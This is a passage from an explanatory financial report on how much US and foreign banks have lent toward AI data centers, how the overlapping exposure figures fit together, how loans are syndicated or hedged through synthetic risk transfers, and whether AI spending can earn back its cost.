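*Potential maximum* means that the Fed counted each guarantee as if the company had to pay the whole amount, although many guarantees will cost nothing. In Cape Fear Advisors' count, support for other companies makes up only about 4 percent of such commitments. The Fed's data stop at the end of June, so they don't include Nvidia's August guarantee for the Ohio campus.

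The Bank of England has published a similar figure, just over $4 trillion, for the hyperscalers' "potential exposure." This figure combines debt and off-balance-sheet commitments, which the Fed warns against doing. It also measures what the technology companies may have to pay, whereas the Fed's $1 trillion exposure figure measures what banks could lose.

### Why the totals overlap

The table shows how the Fed's five measures overlap.

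| Measure | Amount | What it counts | Where the same money can appear again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of the largest banks | Close to $1 trillion | Banks' claims on five groups of borrowers | In the seven companies' debt, if they have drawn on their credit lines |
| New debt in 2026, to October | More than $680 billion | Public deals and Rule 144A securities | In debt outstanding, until the borrower repays it |
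| Public debt outstanding | More than $1.1 trillion | Debt tied to advanced computing, from any year | In the seven companies' debt, if one of them issued it |
| Balance-sheet debt of seven companies | About $800 billion | All their debt, whatever it paid for | In debt outstanding, if it paid for AI |
| Off-balance-sheet commitments of seven companies | More than $3 trillion | Future rent, contract payments and guarantees, at their maximum | In the debts of developers, which use the rent to repay their lenders |

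The invented data center from the previous section, with its $8 billion loan, can illustrate the last and least obvious overlap. The data center earns $1 billion a year after running costs, so a ten-year lease commits the tenant to at least $10 billion of rent. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Stage | Drawn bank loan | Undrawn bank loan | Bonds outstanding | Rent on leases not yet begun |
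|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer signs the lease and the loan | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Construction is half finished | 4 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Tenant moves in, and bonds replace the loan | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Each of the first two rows adds up to $18 billion, although the developer will never owe more than $8 billion. Most of the $10 billion of rent will go toward repaying that $8 billion. In the last row, the lease has begun, so it has moved from the list of future leases to the tenant's balance sheet.

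The $8 billion also counts as new debt in the year of the bond sale, so adding new debt to debt outstanding would count the same bonds twice. If a private credit fund then bought some of those bonds with money borrowed from a bank, the banking system would again be exposed to the project, this time through a loan to the fund.

### The Chicago Fed's count of bank loans

*Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed public count of the loans themselves. Three risk specialists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published it in February. They used data through late 2025 from Form FR Y-14Q, on which the biggest banks give the Fed details of individual business loans every quarter. Their sample includes holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets, among them the US arms of foreign banks.

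The form has no box for AI, so they sorted borrowers by industry code. They called three industries "AI-adjacent":

- Software, which includes software publishers, data processing and hosting companies, and firms that design computer systems.
- Energy, which includes companies that generate, transmit or distribute electricity, and companies that distribute natural gas.
- Semiconductors, which includes makers of chips and of other electronic components.

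They then added up the banks' *commercial and industrial* loans to these companies. Such loans finance a business in general, while *commercial real estate* loans finance a property.

| Borrowers | Credit promised, drawn or not | Portion with a rating of B or below |
|---|---|---|
| Software | $191 billion | $50 billion (26 percent) |
| Energy and semiconductors | About $275 billion | $15 billion (about 5 percent) |
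| All three, as rounded in the study | About $450 billion | $65 billion (about 14 percent) |

Only about $150 billion of the $450 billion was drawn. A borrower rated B or below is highly speculative, with a real risk of default. The share of such borrowers across all the banks' business loans was about 13 percent, so by this measure AI-adjacent borrowers overall were hardly riskier than average. The comparison is approximate because the ratings data leave out unrated loans and some secured lending. Within software, however, the share was twice the average, up from 14 percent in 2019. Many of these weaker software firms are unprofitable and depend on investors for new money, according to the Chicago Fed paper.

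Bank lending to these industries grew much more slowly than the bond market did. Commitments to software companies rose about 27 percent, from $150 billion in early 2022 to $191 billion in late 2025. Commitments to all three industries were about $250 billion in 2015, or 9 percent of the banks' business lending. That share rose gradually to 13 percent by late 2025, and part of the increase predates the AI boom.

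Because the $450 billion is based on industry codes, it includes some lending unrelated to AI and misses some AI lending. Companies that distribute natural gas to homes and firms that set up payroll software both count as AI-adjacent. Data centers used only about 8 percent of US electricity when the study came out, so most of what utilities borrow serves other customers. The study acknowledges that not every company in these industries has anything to do with AI.

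The figure is too small because some large AI borrowers may be classified under other industries. Amazon earns most of its revenue from retail, and a bank that classifies it as a retailer would leave its credit line out of the count. A neocloud such as CoreWeave would probably fall under data processing and hosting, which these figures count as "software". A reader who takes that label literally could miss some of the lending most directly tied to GPUs.

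### Few late payments so far

The study found little sign of trouble in loans to AI-adjacent industries, whose average delinquency rate was in line with that of the banks' whole portfolio. It treats a loan as *delinquent* if the borrower is at least 90 days late or the bank has put it on nonaccrual status, meaning the bank has stopped recording unpaid interest as income.

In the third quarter of 2025, every large bank's delinquent software loans were less than 0.5 percent of its *tier 1 capital*, a slightly broader measure than CET1. Delinquent energy and semiconductor loans together were less than 0.15 percent. A bank with $100 billion of tier 1 capital would have had less than $500 million of delinquent software loans and less than $150 million of delinquent energy and semiconductor loans.

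These numbers are reassuring, but low delinquency is weaker evidence during a lending boom because new loans rarely go bad in their first months. If a bank has $100 billion of loans and $1.5 billion of them are delinquent, the rate is 1.5 percent. If it lends another $100 billion the next year, the rate falls to 0.75 percent, even though the same $1.5 billion is still delinquent. This effect matters more for data-center construction, where lending grew fast, than for the study's three industries, where it grew slowly.

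Delinquency rates are even less informative for construction loans. The loan often covers the interest, so a project can be late, over budget and short of power without the developer missing a payment. In October 2026, investors called $18 billion of loans for an Oracle campus "stressed", but that alone would not have made the loans count as delinquent.

### The missing data-center loans

The $450 billion excludes commercial real estate loans, which include many data-center loans. The Chicago Fed paper had much less data on these, because the banks' reports group most data centers with warehouses and other industrial property. The delinquency rate for the whole group was 1.6 percent in the third quarter of 2025, among the lowest of any property type. Because the group consists mostly of warehouses, its average rate could easily stay low even in a bad year for data centers.

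MSCI Real Capital Analytics, a private data firm, counted $14.9 billion of bank loans for data centers in the year to September 2025. That seems small beside the deals described in the previous section. The $6.92 billion loan to QTS in December 2025, just outside the period, is nearly half the year's total, and the $38 billion loan for campuses leased by Oracle is more than twice the total. MSCI may have missed some construction loans, or the market may have grown very quickly after September. In either case, $14.9 billion is a poor guide to what banks held by the end of 2026.

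The study also states that large banks have no material concentration in data centers. It gives no percentage, and the researchers acknowledge that one is difficult to calculate from the available data. They may well have been right about late 2025, since they could consult confidential supervisory records, which they say showed banks taking notable shares of some of the largest deals. But readers can't check the claim, and banks have been lending for another year since then.

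The Chicago study's $450 billion and the Fed's $1 trillion are compatible because they cover different borrowers and dates. The Fed's figure is from about a year later and adds real estate developers, special-purpose entities and private credit vehicles. It also seems to leave out smaller software companies, which the Chicago study includes. No published figure separates growth in lending from the change in definition, so the two totals can't be used to measure how much bank exposure grew over the year.

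Comparisons with other debt have a similar problem. The Chicago study quotes an estimate by JPMorgan analysts that AI companies had issued about $1.2 trillion of debt. The Fed's later figure for public AI debt in October 2026 was slightly lower, at $1.1 trillion, even though it followed the heaviest year of borrowing so far and AI companies had not paid down their debts. The most likely explanation is that the analysts counted most of what those companies owed, while the Fed counted only debt tied to advanced computing.

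### Loans to other lenders

Neither figure shows how much bank money reaches AI through nonbank lenders. The Fed included private credit vehicles in its $1 trillion but published no separate amount for them. The Chicago Fed paper leaves this lending out and notes that it is difficult to measure with the regulatory data.

In its weekly survey of commercial banks, the Fed publishes their total loans to all nonbank lenders, which it calls "nondepository financial institutions." The total passed $1 trillion by the spring of 2025 and continued to rise that year. Some of the increase came from banks moving existing loans into the category after regulators tightened the definitions. The total includes money that nonbank lenders have already drawn, but not credit that banks have promised them and they haven't yet used.

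Most of these borrowers have no special connection to AI. The borrowers include mortgage companies, consumer finance companies and private equity funds, as well as the private credit funds that lend to data centers. Larger banks have to report how much they lend to each kind of institution, but not what the institution does with the money, so a loan to a private credit fund is reported the same way whether the fund lends to data centers or dental practices.

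The bank itself often knows more. If it has lent against loans the fund made, it usually receives a list of them. If it has lent against investors' promises of cash, it may know only the fund's general strategy, since the fund may not have chosen its investments yet. Even a full list may not be enough to identify AI exposure, because a loan to an equipment-leasing company or an electrical contractor can depend on data-center construction even if the list doesn't show it.

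If AI accounted for 5 percent of $1 trillion in loans to nonbank lenders, the banks' indirect exposure would be $50 billion. At 20 percent, it would be $200 billion, more than all the drawn loans in the Chicago Fed's count. Morgan Stanley projects that private credit will supply about $800 billion for AI data centers from 2025 to 2028. For every tenth of that sum that private lenders borrow from banks, the banks would have $80 billion at risk, some of it outside the United States.

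Fed governor Barr said in his November speech that "it is hard to know where risk resides." According to the Fed, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt vehicles hold the riskier portions of the debt that developers raise against their leases. Business development companies, which are investment funds that lend mostly to midsize businesses, also hold some of it. These investors would lose money first, but banks lend to several of these groups and could lose money later.

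### How large is $1 trillion for the banks?

For large US banks, $1 trillion is a small share of total assets. In the Chicago Fed study, AI-adjacent companies had drawn $150 billion, an average of about 0.8 percent of a large bank's assets. If that average holds for the whole group, the banks had roughly $19 trillion in assets, and $1 trillion is a little over 5 percent of that. The true share at the banks in the Fed's figure is probably somewhat higher, because the Fed counted only the largest bank holding companies, which may be a smaller group than the study's.

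The share is larger when measured against loans. US commercial banks had roughly $13 trillion of loans in late 2025, according to the Fed's weekly survey, so $1 trillion would equal nearly 8 percent. This comparison is also imperfect, because the $13 trillion includes banks of every size but excludes undrawn credit.

The main reason to be careful with these percentages is that undrawn credit counts toward a bank's exposure but not toward its assets. In the Chicago Fed's data, borrowers had drawn a third of their credit. If the same were true of the $1 trillion, the banks would have lent about $330 billion, which is less than 2 percent of $19 trillion in assets and about 2.5 percent of all bank loans.

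The share of credit that borrowers have actually drawn is probably higher than one in three. Large technology companies leave most of their credit lines unused, but developers draw on a construction loan until the building is finished, and private credit funds borrow in order to lend. If all the borrowers drew the rest of their credit, these loans would rise from less than 2 percent of the banks' assets to more than 5 percent.

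## Which banks carry the risk, and how do they pass it on?

*How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* (Crosman, 2026) lists six large US banks among the main backers of data centers: JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. How much each has at risk is much harder to determine, because their accounts don't report AI separately. The best public guide to any one bank's exposure is the list of deals it has joined.

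A bank named in a deal may keep all of the loan, a small part of it or nothing, so its name alone doesn't show how much risk it carries. In 2025, JPMorgan lent $7 billion for the second phase of a Texas campus that Oracle leases, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development*. In November 2026, Citigroup and Wells Fargo lent $513 million toward Blue Owl's $780 million purchase of a Virginia data center, according to Cornfield (2026), *Blue Owl Acquires Northern Virginia Data Center for $780M*. The Virginia loan covers 66 percent of the price, so a sale could still repay the banks if the building lost about a third of its value.

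Wells Fargo's securities arm and the investment bank Evercore arranged a $2 billion credit line for the developer Vantage Data Centers, but a dozen insurers and other institutions supplied the money, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Vantage's $2 Billion Is Not Backed by Data Centers. Not Yet*.

Foreign banks also carry a good deal of the risk. The Star's *Banks sell US$3bil debt for Meta’s data centre* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a group of banks that included France's Natixis and Société Générale and Japan's MUFG was selling on $3 billion of loans for an Ohio data center that Meta backs. The size of a US project's loan is therefore a poor measure of how much US banks could lose on it.

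### A few enormous loans

Mason estimates that lenders committed $121.91 billion to data-center properties in 2025. The average loan in Mason's S&P data was $1.2 billion, which implies roughly 100 loans. The median was only $40 million, so the smaller half of the loans total at most about $2 billion, less than 2 percent of the money.

Mason found the loans by matching a list of data centers to mortgage records. This matching can go wrong when a site has no street number yet or the owner uses an unfamiliar company name. Mason checked the mortgages above $500 million by hand, which made up 80 percent of the total amount. Errors are therefore most likely among the smaller loans, and even if the data missed half of those, the large loans would still make up most of the total.

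Mason's figure of $121.91 billion is about eight times the $14.9 billion of bank loans that MSCI counted for the year to September 2025. Mason's figure covers all types of lenders and includes credit lines at their maximum, which explains some of the gap.

Because there are so few large loans, a bank's results depend on which deals it joined and how much of each it kept. The $6.92 billion loan to QTS had 11 lenders, including Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. An equal split would give each about $630 million, more than 15 times the size of the median loan. A bank with shares in five giant projects could lose nothing or a great deal, because it has too few loans for losses to average out as they probably would across a hundred small data-center mortgages.

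### Regional and community banks

Regions Financial, an Alabama-based bank preparing for an AI slowdown, is in a different position from the Wall Street lenders. On its July 17 earnings call (Regions Financial, 2026), RBC Capital Markets analyst Gerard Cassidy recalled the fiber-optic boom and asked how the bank monitors customers connected to AI. He assumed that Regions mostly doesn't finance data-center construction. The executives did not dispute this, but they gave no figure for such lending.

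John Turner, the chief executive of Regions, said the bank runs stress analyses that assume a sector weakens and trace which companies and industries that would affect. Anil Chadha, the chief financial officer, said Regions is cautious about growing in such areas until it has the results. This is a sensible way to look for indirect exposure, but it only works if the bank knows how much of each customer's business depends on AI. For example, an electrical contractor may not tell the bank that most of its orders come from two data centers.

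Regions is probably also exposed to AI through its lending to power companies. Loans to the power and utilities industries contributed to its loan growth in the second quarter, but Regions did not say on the call how much of that lending was for data centers.

Smaller banks can have more at stake than the size of their loans suggests. PCBB's *Data Centers, AI, and CFIs* (2026), a newsletter for community banks, describes four such banks that took part in data-center mortgages in Maricopa County, Arizona, with loans of $10 million to $20 million. For a bank with $2 billion in assets and $200 million in capital, a $20 million loan is 10 percent of its capital. A bank with $200 billion in capital would have to lend $20 billion to one project to be as concentrated.

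A community bank may also lend to the contractors, shops and housing developers around the site, all of which would suffer if the project stopped. PCBB therefore advises banks to limit their total exposure to any single data center or local employer.

### $38 billion for two Oracle campuses

The best-documented attempt to pass on AI loans involves two campuses that Vantage is developing for Oracle in Shackelford County, Texas, and in Wisconsin. Oracle is to use them to supply computing power to OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025), JPMorgan and MUFG were leading the financing in September 2025, and several banks had already committed to the Texas part.

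The Texas loan was $23.25 billion and the Wisconsin loan was $14.75 billion. The Edge Singapore reported that Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, BNP Paribas, Société Générale and the Japanese bank SMBC received portions after a first round.

In this kind of syndication, the lead banks promise the money first, so that the developer can start building, and then look for other lenders to take over most of it. A bank that promises $5 billion may intend to keep only $1 billion. Until it finds lenders for the other $4 billion, it has to fund that amount itself if the developer asks for it.

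Investors seemed easy to find at first, and The Edge Singapore described them as clamoring for such deals. But more Oracle debt followed almost at once. In early November 2025, about 20 banks separately lent roughly $18 billion for Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). SMBC, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and MUFG ran that loan, and all four were already lending to the Texas and Wisconsin projects. Within about two months, the banks had taken on about $56 billion of loans that depended largely on one tenant. Oracle had also sold $18 billion of its own bonds.

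By May 2026, JPMorgan and MUFG had spent more than six months trying to distribute the $38 billion, according to Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt* (2026). Some banks reportedly offered their portions to nonbank investors at a discount. eMarketer's *AI data centers prove a catch-22 for banks*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, explains that many potential buyers already had as much Oracle exposure as they could take.

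The size of the loans was itself a difficulty. At $630 million per lender, the average share in the QTS deal, the two campuses would need about 60 lenders. Matthew Moniot of the investment firm Man Group, quoted by Tech Newsday, said "Banks very quickly start choking" with sums like these.

Buyers also had a political reason to hesitate. In April, Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centers of 20 megawatts or more. The governor vetoed it, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, but lenders could no longer assume that other states would welcome data centers.

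Banks were still selling parts of the loans in November. Société Générale was looking for buyers for about $300 million of Texas and Wisconsin debt, with quotes above 90 cents on the dollar, according to 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. People familiar with the sales described them as routine portfolio management rather than an escape from bad loans. They also said sales had been going on for months, and banks sped them up after the midterm elections because they thought the Democrats' victory could bring stricter rules for data centers.

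### How a limit stops a good loan

A *concentration limit* is a bank's cap on how much it may have at risk with one borrower, tenant or industry. US law generally stops a national bank from lending more than 15 percent of its capital to one borrower without extra collateral. For a bank with $200 billion of capital, that would be $30 billion, so the largest banks are likely to reach their own limits long before the legal one. The Decoder reports that banks have been hitting their internal limits.

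Suppose a bank limits its exposure to any one tenant to $3 billion. It has promised $1.2 billion to a campus in Texas, $0.8 billion to one in Wisconsin and $0.7 billion to one in New Mexico, all with the same tenant, and has given the tenant itself a $0.3 billion credit line. The bank has reached its limit because all four loans depend on that company's payments, even though the borrowers are different and each loan may look modest by itself.

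If the tenant now signs a lease for a fourth campus, the bank has to turn the developer down, even if the loan looks safe and pays well. The bank may reach its limit before it has paid out much of the money, because a careful bank counts the full amount it has committed, and a developer draws a construction loan over several years. The bank can lend again only when an existing loan is repaid or another investor takes over part of the exposure.

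Slow sales left banks holding Oracle debt, which reduced what they could lend to new AI projects, according to eMarketer. Developers then turn to other lenders. In April 2026, Bank of America was in talks with the bond manager Pimco about roughly $14 billion of debt for an Oracle data center in Michigan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pimco Said to Weigh $14 Billion Debt Deal for Oracle Data Center* (2026). Pimco could then sell some of that debt to other investors.

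### What does 90 cents on the dollar mean?

A loan can trade below its full value even if nobody expects a default. Suppose a loan has four years left and pays 6 percent, but buyers now want 8 percent for similar risks. They lose 2 cents a year for each dollar of the loan, and those missing payments are worth about 6.6 cents today:

2 cents × (1 − 1.08⁻⁴) ÷ 0.08 ≈ 6.6 cents

The buyers would pay a little over 93 cents. A price above 90 cents is therefore consistent with their expecting full repayment, though it could also reflect some fear of loss.

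At 90 cents on the dollar, Société Générale would lose $30 million on its $300 million. If the developers had drawn the whole $38 billion and all of it were valued at that price, the lenders together would lose $3.8 billion, spread over many banks in several countries.

A bank that plans to keep a loan normally records what the borrower owes, minus a provision for expected losses, and doesn't have to mark the loan down when other lenders sell cheaply. If it sells at a discount, it takes an actual loss. That gives banks a reason to wait, which is probably part of why the distribution took so long. A bank that sells anyway may value the room it frees under its limit more than the 10 cents it gives up.

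Project Jupiter in New Mexico is a more worrying case. Delays in power permits have held it up, and Oracle has sent the developer a *force majeure* notice, a claim that events outside Oracle's control excuse or delay its obligations. Sing Tao Daily (星島日報) puts the loan's likely price at around 85 cents on the dollar.

*A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) describes an auction in which the Dutch bank ING reportedly offered a dozen data-center loans at once, with sealed bids due on November 19. Banks usually sell such loans quietly and one at a time. The $500 million auction included a $25 million piece of the New Mexico loan, and selling that piece at 85 cents on the dollar would cost ING less than $4 million. Nobody involved had said that any of the loans were impaired, and Ehsan points out that a bank might sell just to reduce its exposure to one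 industry.

### How synthetic risk transfer works

A bank that can't or doesn't want to sell a loan can pass on some of the possible losses through a synthetic risk transfer, also called a significant risk transfer (SRT). JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and SMBC have been exploring such deals for data-center loans, alongside private sales of debt.

Take an invented bank with a $2 billion pool of loans. The deal works as follows:

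1. The bank picks the loans and keeps them. The borrowers go on paying the bank.
2. Investors agree to bear the first $250 million of losses. They usually pay the $250 million up front by buying a *credit-linked note*, a bond whose repayment depends on how the loans perform.
3. The bank pays the investors interest and a fee for taking the risk.
4. When a borrower defaults and the bank works out its loss, it subtracts that loss from what it owes the investors.
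5. At the end of the deal, the investors get back whatever is left of their $250 million.

| Losses on the pool | Investors lose | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | 0 |
| $250 million | $250 million | 0 |
| $400 million | $250 million | $150 million |
| $800 million | $250 million | $550 million |

The bank has protected itself well against moderate losses, but it still bears all losses above $250 million and must provide the money when borrowers draw on their credit.

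The main attraction is usually capital. Before the deal, the loans count in full toward the bank's risk-weighted assets. If the bank holds capital equal to 10 percent of those assets, it needs $200 million. Afterwards, it has $1.75 billion of risk left, and US rules may let it count that part at only 20 percent:

$1,750 million × 20% × 10% = $35 million

The deal frees $165 million of capital, which the bank can use to support new loans or return to shareholders. If the fee is 8 percent of the $250 million, the bank pays $20 million a year, or about 12 percent of the freed capital. That may be worthwhile for a bank that can earn more on new business. A 12 percent fee would cost $30 million a year, or 18 percent of the freed capital, and far fewer banks would want the deal.

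### When does the 20 percent weight apply?

The 20 percent is a minimum in the Federal Reserve's capital rule, Regulation Q, and a bank has to earn it. The rule's standard formula for the retained part is, leaving out a negligible term:

Risk weight = 1,250% × 0.5K × e^(−(A − K) ÷ 0.5K) ÷ (1 − A)

*A* is the share of the pool's losses that investors cover first, here 12.5 percent. *K* is the basic capital charge on the loans, 8 percent for ordinary business loans that are all up to date. The formula gives about 18.6 percent, so the 20 percent minimum applies. If investors covered much less than $250 million, the weight would be higher and the bank would save less capital.

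The protection must also be legally enforceable, and investors can't have the right to cancel it because the loans get worse. A fund's promise to pay later generally wouldn't count on its own, so investors put up cash. In 2023 the Fed clarified that notes a bank issues directly can also qualify if the Fed gives permission.

The saving can shrink after the deal is done. *K* rises when borrowers fall at least 90 days behind or default:

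K = 8% × (1 − W) + 50% × W

*W* is the share of the pool in trouble. If the pool consists of 200 loans of $10 million and one is 90 days late, *W* is 0.5 percent. The risk weight rises to about 20.6 percent, and required capital goes from $35 million to $36 million. If the pool consists of ten loans of $200 million and one is late, *W* is 10 percent. The risk weight rises to about 83 percent, and required capital goes to $145 million. The bank loses most of the capital relief it had gained, even though no one has lost any money on the loans yet.

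### Ten borrowers or two hundred

Banks usually arrange risk transfers for large, varied pools, such as hundreds of loans to companies in different industries. Pools of data center loans are less varied. Frank Benhamou, a portfolio manager at Cheyne Capital, told the Financial Times that they have few operators, are extremely concentrated and carry significant construction risk. "You expect to be paid a bit more for it," Benhamou said, as quoted by Tech Newsday.

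The number of borrowers also affects how much risk the bank keeps. Suppose each loan in the $2 billion pool has a 5 percent chance of defaulting during the deal, and the bank loses 40 percent of any loan that defaults. Expected losses are $40 million however many borrowers are in the pool, but the number of borrowers changes who bears those losses.

| Pool | Chance that losses exceed $250 million | Investors' expected loss | Bank's expected loss |
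|---|---|---|---|
| 200 unrelated loans of $10 million | Practically zero | $40 million | Practically zero |
| 10 unrelated loans of $200 million | About 1 in 1,000 | Almost $40 million | Less than $0.1 million |
| 10 loans of $200 million that all fail if one tenant fails | 1 in 20 | $12.5 million | $27.5 million |

In the first pool, 63 of the 200 borrowers would have to default before the bank lost anything. In the second, four of the ten would. In the third, one failure causes all ten loans to default. The loss is $800 million, of which the investors bear $250 million and the bank bears $550 million.

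The same contract that removes nearly all the expected losses from a varied pool removes less than a third of them from a pool with a single tenant. The standard US formula still gives the bank a 20 percent risk weight in all three cases, as long as borrowers are paying on time, because it has no term for the number of borrowers or how likely they are to default together. Supervisors can object to a particular deal, but the formula would not prevent it.

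By this arithmetic, investors should expect to lose less on the single-tenant pool, which seems to contradict Benhamou. But they could lose everything at once, with no good loans to offset the loss, and construction risk may push the chance of default well above 5 percent. A real pool of data-center loans probably falls between the last two rows, since it would have several tenants who all depend on demand for AI.

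### Who buys the protection?

The buyers of these notes, who in effect sell protection to the bank, are mostly credit funds, insurers and other large investors. Although these buyers are outside the banking system, the notes move at most part of the risk out of the banks.

Some of the risk can stay with banks, because banks sometimes lend to the buyers. The International Monetary Fund warned in 2024 of anecdotal evidence that banks were helping credit funds pay for notes issued by other banks. Suppose a fund buys the $250 million note with $100 million from its own investors and $150 million from a second bank, which takes the note as collateral. The pool then loses $200 million, leaving the note worth $50 million. The first bank loses nothing, but the fund's investors lose their $100 million and the second bank loses the other $100 million, so only half of the loss has left the banks.

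It isn't known how much of the protection on AI loans depends on bank money. Funds that use no borrowed money take the risk out of the banking system, up to the amount they have paid in.

Another weakness is that the protection can expire before the loan is repaid. If it ends after four years but the developer can't refinance and needs a fifth year, the bank has to find new protection or carry the whole risk again. Investors who have just lost money on data centers may refuse or ask for a much higher fee. Without new protection, required capital on the hypothetical pool would go back toward $200 million when the bank has the least capital to spare.

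The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, analyzes how far banks rely on the sellers of this protection. In the foreword, the ECB warns that banks could suffer through their strong links with nonbank lenders, even if their own exposure to a fall in AI-related assets is not material. The review covers the euro area, but banks such as BNP Paribas and Société Générale lend to the same US projects as JPMorgan. The ECB and the Bank of England have begun reviewing banks' data-center loans, according to 星島日報.

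### The case for spreading the risk

Banks have a good argument that passing on risk makes them safer. If the QTS project failed and lenders recovered only half their money, a bank holding the whole $6.92 billion loan would lose almost $3.5 billion. With 11 equal lenders, each would lose about $315 million. For JPMorgan, which earns more than $50 billion a year, that would be two or three days of profit.

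Cash-funded protection also has an advantage over the guarantees that failed in 2008, because the bank already has the money, even if the fund that bought the note is out of business when a borrower defaults. Insurers with obligations decades away are in some ways better owners of long-term debt than banks, whose depositors can withdraw their money at any time.

Banks also benefit from having to find buyers. Moniot said that a bank's chief risk officer should ask anyone proposing a multibillion-dollar loan to one project how the bank will sell it down. If outside investors want a discount or a high fee, the bank learns that its original terms may have been too generous. The slow sale of the Oracle loans embarrassed the banks, but it also appears to have made them more careful about the next loan.

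Sharing loans among banks works best when projects fail for separate reasons. Imagine ten banks that have each made one $5 billion data-center loan, and suppose a failed project repays half of its debt. If one project burns down without insurance, its lender loses $2.5 billion. If the banks had divided every loan equally, each would lose only $250 million. But if all ten projects fail because demand for AI collapses, every bank loses $2.5 billion whether or not they shared the loans. To reduce that loss, the banks would have to pass some of the debt to investors who don't borrow from banks themselves, or make fewer loans.

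## Is AI investment a bubble?

Lenders need a narrower definition of a bubble than high share prices. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) provides one by comparing AI with earlier investment booms, in each of which a real technological breakthrough attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify. By that standard, AI investment is a bubble if the data centers built during the current boom earn too little over their useful lives to cover their running costs, repay their construction and equipment costs, and give investors a normal return. Nobody can be sure until the equipment wears out, but revenue, prices and cash flow provide evidence every quarter.

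This definition separates three questions that people often confuse: whether AI works, whether people use it, and whether it earns enough to cover what companies spent on it.

AI clearly works for many tasks. The BIS reviewed studies of individual tasks, which often found time savings of 20 to 50 percent. AI models have also improved faster than most forecasters expected. People are paying for AI, and Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

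AI could work well and still earn too little to cover the investment in it. Suppose an AI service saves a law firm $1,000 of work. A company with no rivals might charge $500 for it, but if five companies sell equally good versions, the price might fall to $20. The law firm would probably use the service more at that price, but the sellers may never recover the cost of their data centers. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an earlier essay by the investor David Cahn, described the big technology companies' spending as effectively a subsidy for startups. Cahn thought the spending would matter for AI's progress whether or not it paid off before the equipment lost its value.

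Investors in AI could make a reasonable bet and still lose money. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work out what investors would have to expect for the spending to make sense. They find that it fits a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. They then assume a two-year period with a 50 percent chance each year of another jump of that size. If the two years are independent, there is a one-in-four chance that no jump comes. A bank's loss on an unpaid loan would be the same whether or not the investment had been reasonable.

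### Where the $1.5 trillion comes from

Cahn, who works at the venture capital firm Sequoia, has repeatedly estimated how much customers must spend on AI to justify the construction. His estimate was $200 billion in September 2023, $600 billion in June 2024 and $840 billion in June 2025. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) raised it to $1.5 trillion in July.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Hyperscalers will spend about $750 billion on data centers in 2026.
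2. The hyperscaler and the company selling the AI product together need a 50 percent margin. Half of what customers pay can go toward the data center, and the rest has to cover other costs and profit.
3. Customers therefore have to pay $750 billion ÷ 0.5 = $1.5 trillion.

Cahn also derives his figure from Nvidia's sales. He takes the annualized data-center revenue he expects for Nvidia's fourth quarter, doubles it to include everything else in a data center, and doubles it again for the margin. His figure therefore implies Nvidia data-center revenue of about $375 billion a year. Nvidia has already passed that pace. On November 17 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centers, which puts data-center revenue at roughly $430 billion a year. Cahn's method would now give about $1.7 trillion.

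The two methods overlap, which makes their agreement less significant. Much of hyperscalers' spending is on Nvidia products, so both methods measure roughly the same costs, and both use the same 50 percent margin. They support the $750 billion figure but provide no separate evidence for doubling it.

The $1.5 trillion is revenue over the equipment's whole life, so the amount needed each year depends on how long the equipment lasts. The table shows the annual amount for different equipment lifetimes and margins, with $750 billion of spending in every case.

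| Margin | Total revenue needed | Per year, if it lasts 3 years | Per year, if it lasts 5 years | Per year, if it lasts 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | $1.07 trillion | $357 billion | $214 billion | $153 billion |
| 50 percent (Cahn) | $1.5 trillion | $500 billion | $300 billion | $214 billion |
| 60 percent | $1.88 trillion | $625 billion | $375 billion | $268 billion |

Thompson estimates that GPUs last three to seven years. Buildings last much longer, so the investment as a whole can take longer to earn back its cost than the GPUs' short life suggests.

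These amounts cover only one year of construction. If hyperscalers spent $750 billion every year on equipment that lasted five years, they would have five generations of it by the fifth year. Each would need $300 billion in annual revenue, for a total of $1.5 trillion a year. Cahn estimates that everything built since ChatGPT launched in late 2022 will need roughly $3 trillion in revenue over its lifetime.

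Cahn's estimate also counts all the hyperscalers' data-center spending as AI spending, which pushes it up because some of those servers run ordinary websites and company databases. Leaving out neoclouds and other builders pushes it down. Cahn expects the method based on Nvidia's sales to underestimate by a growing amount, because it misses chips that Google and others design for themselves and because memory has become much more expensive.

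Missing the target would not necessarily hurt lenders. If customers paid $1 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion, the companies could still recover the $750 billion and have $250 billion left for everything else. Shareholders would do poorly, but most of the debt could probably still be repaid. Some borrowers might still fail, because the revenue would be spread unevenly across data centers.

### When suppliers finance their own customers

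Chip makers and hyperscalers invest in some of the companies that order chips and computing power from them. This circular financing makes orders less reliable as evidence of demand.

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, but so far no outside customer has paid for anything. If the AI company then earns $3 billion from its own customers, that $3 billion is a better measure of demand for AI than the $10 billion.

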